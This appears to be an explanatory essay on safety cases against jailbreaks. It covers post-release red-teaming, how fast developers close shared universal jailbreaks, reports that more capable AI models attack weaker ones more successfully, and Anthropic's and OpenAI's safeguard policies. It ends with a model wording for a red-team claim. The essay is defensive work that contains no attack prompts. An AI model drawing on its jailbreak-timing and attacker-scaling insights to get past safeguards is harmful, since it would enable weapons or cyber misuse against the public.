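Clymer and colleagues expect people to share jailbreaks, so they add rules for after release. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks as long as the model is on sale, including on social media and black markets. It has the budget to buy what a novice could buy there. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

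In a simulation used to test the one-month period, novices started attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards completely. The novices still needed time to carry out their attempts, so the risk took three months to pass the limit. That left time for a one-month response.

This handles the sharing problem well when attempts are slow and the developer notices quickly. But the three months come from the example's settings, and the authors call the one-month period arbitrary. The month also starts only when the developer identifies the growing risk. In the simulation, the developer has up to two months to notice, but a jailbreak shared in a private group could stay hidden for longer. The simulation also assumes that the news doesn't lead more people to try.

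In the worked example, closing the jailbreak within a month would be too slow to prevent every success. With 1,000 attempts starting evenly over the year, about 27 novices would begin in the first ten days after the jailbreak appeared. If the developer closed it on day 30, all of them would have had the 20 days they needed, and about ten would have persisted long enough to finish. That is roughly as many as would normally finish in four years, not counting people who were already partway through when the jailbreak appeared. If the developer closed it in under 20 days, nobody who started from nothing could finish. A developer should therefore set its deadline for closing a jailbreak shorter than the shortest realistic attempt, and count the time it takes to notice the jailbreak towards that deadline.

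Assumptions about response time can also go out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the time it gives software vendors to fix serious flaws found by its models from 90 days to 30, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports. The company said it could no longer assume that fixes move at human speed or that others are unlikely to find the same flaw. Jailbreaks are a different kind of weakness, but attackers with capable AI tools could similarly leave a developer less time to respond.

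The approach fails when a few answers are enough to cause the harm. An attacker who needs three requests instead of 60 finishes on the first day, so a response that takes a week or a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify for such threats and leave those that unfold quickly to future work. Many cyberattacks are probably threats of this kind, since one working exploit can do the damage.

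Threats with many routes to harm are also difficult to assess, because no set of requests can cover them all. One proposal is to test harmful tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with the rest.

### What should trigger a new search

The AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, describes a safety case as an ongoing process. In practice, several kinds of event should prompt a developer to search again:

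| Event | What it can change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer patches, retrains or loosens a safeguard | Time needed to evade it | Old attacks first, then an open search for new ones |
| A new model or tool goes behind the same safeguards | Usefulness of each answer, and possibly evasion time | Capabilities and safeguards |
| Someone publishes or sells a new attack method | Evasion time for everybody | The method and variations on it |
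| Attackers gain access to a better AI model | Skill and number of effective searchers | Automated attacks that use that model |
| Monitoring finds a successful attack | Evasion time, and confidence in earlier tests | Similar attacks, and why the red team missed this one |
| A set period passes with none of these | Unknown | A fresh search by people who haven't attacked the system before |

A developer that patches every day can't run a month-long trial after each patch, so it can rerun known attacks automatically each time, keep a smaller, open-ended search for new attacks going, and save full trials for larger changes.

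The need to update a risk estimate is easiest to miss when AI attackers improve, because the developer's own system may not have changed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) reports that more capable models are better at attacking other models, and that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. After release, a safeguarded model's capability stays the same while the models available to attackers improve. The paper warns that increasingly capable open models raise the risk for existing systems.

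If the capability gap between attacker and model also determines whether human red-teamers succeed, they may fail against future models that a strong AI attacker could still break. AISI's contest data showed little sign of this pattern, so it is uncertain how far it holds for human attackers. A developer can avoid depending on the answer by using both people and the best available AI attackers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

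Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers both the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises safeguards that include classifiers at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks. The classifier standard is hard to apply because the early versions differed greatly in how well they withstood attack.

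The recommendation for the industry is closer to a safety case, in which developers make a strong argument that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that the developer blocks within days might be consistent with this standard, so evidence about response time matters as well as evidence from searches for jailbreaks. For models that could help create novel weapons, the standard also covers attacks by well-resourced teams, and a bounty in which amateurs failed to find a jailbreak would be weak evidence about what those teams could do. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons but says it can't guarantee this.

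Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The current policy is less firmly worded and relies more on published reasoning. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months that discusses how effective its safeguards are, and must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A new attack method doesn't trigger an extra analysis, and the thresholds don't specify a minimum search effort or a deadline for responding to a jailbreak.

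OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, a model with High biological or chemical capability needs misuse safeguards before external release. The commentary argues that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

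In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI treats the model as High in both cyber and biological capability and says its safeguards are enough to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI could still be right if monitoring and account enforcement stop most of the misuse that those jailbreaks allow, but the "sufficiently minimize" standard doesn't specify how an outsider could check this.

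OpenAI has since said it is tightening its process. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that OpenAI evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development, with a safety review before a model can advance. If the safety cases cover misuse, they would be the natural place to state how red-teamers' failure to break the safeguards changed the risk estimate.

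### Wording a claim that the evidence supports

A developer can make a defensible claim by separating what happened in testing from what it infers, and by saying when the claim expires. Suppose, for example, that 30 people search separately for a way past the safeguards and all fail. If each person's search counts as one observation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the next comparable person's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10%.

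> From 2 to 27 March, 30 red-teamers attacked the same version of the model and its classifiers that we released on 10 April. We hired them for their record of breaking similar safeguards. Each worked alone for 100 hours and could see the classifiers' verdicts, which users cannot. We did not ban their accounts. We gave them 60 biological requests and counted a strategy as a universal jailbreak if it got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on 45 of them. We fixed this rule before the test, and an outside institute holds a dated copy. No attack met it, and the best passed on 11 requests. Our grader misses about 4% of harmful answers, so experts also read the results of the 20 best attacks. We ran no other search on this version. We infer, with 95% confidence, that another person with similar skills, tools and access would have at most a 10% chance of finding such a jailbreak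 in 100 hours alone. We make no claim about cyber requests, teams that share their progress or attackers with better tools. A universal jailbreak may exist, and our risk estimate assumes a 10% chance that someone will share one this year. We are still searching. When we find a shared jailbreak, we aim to block it or withdraw the model within seven days, which took four days in our last drill. This claim expires on 10 October, or sooner if we change the model or its safeguards, if a new attack method appears, or if attackers gain access to a significantly better AI model.
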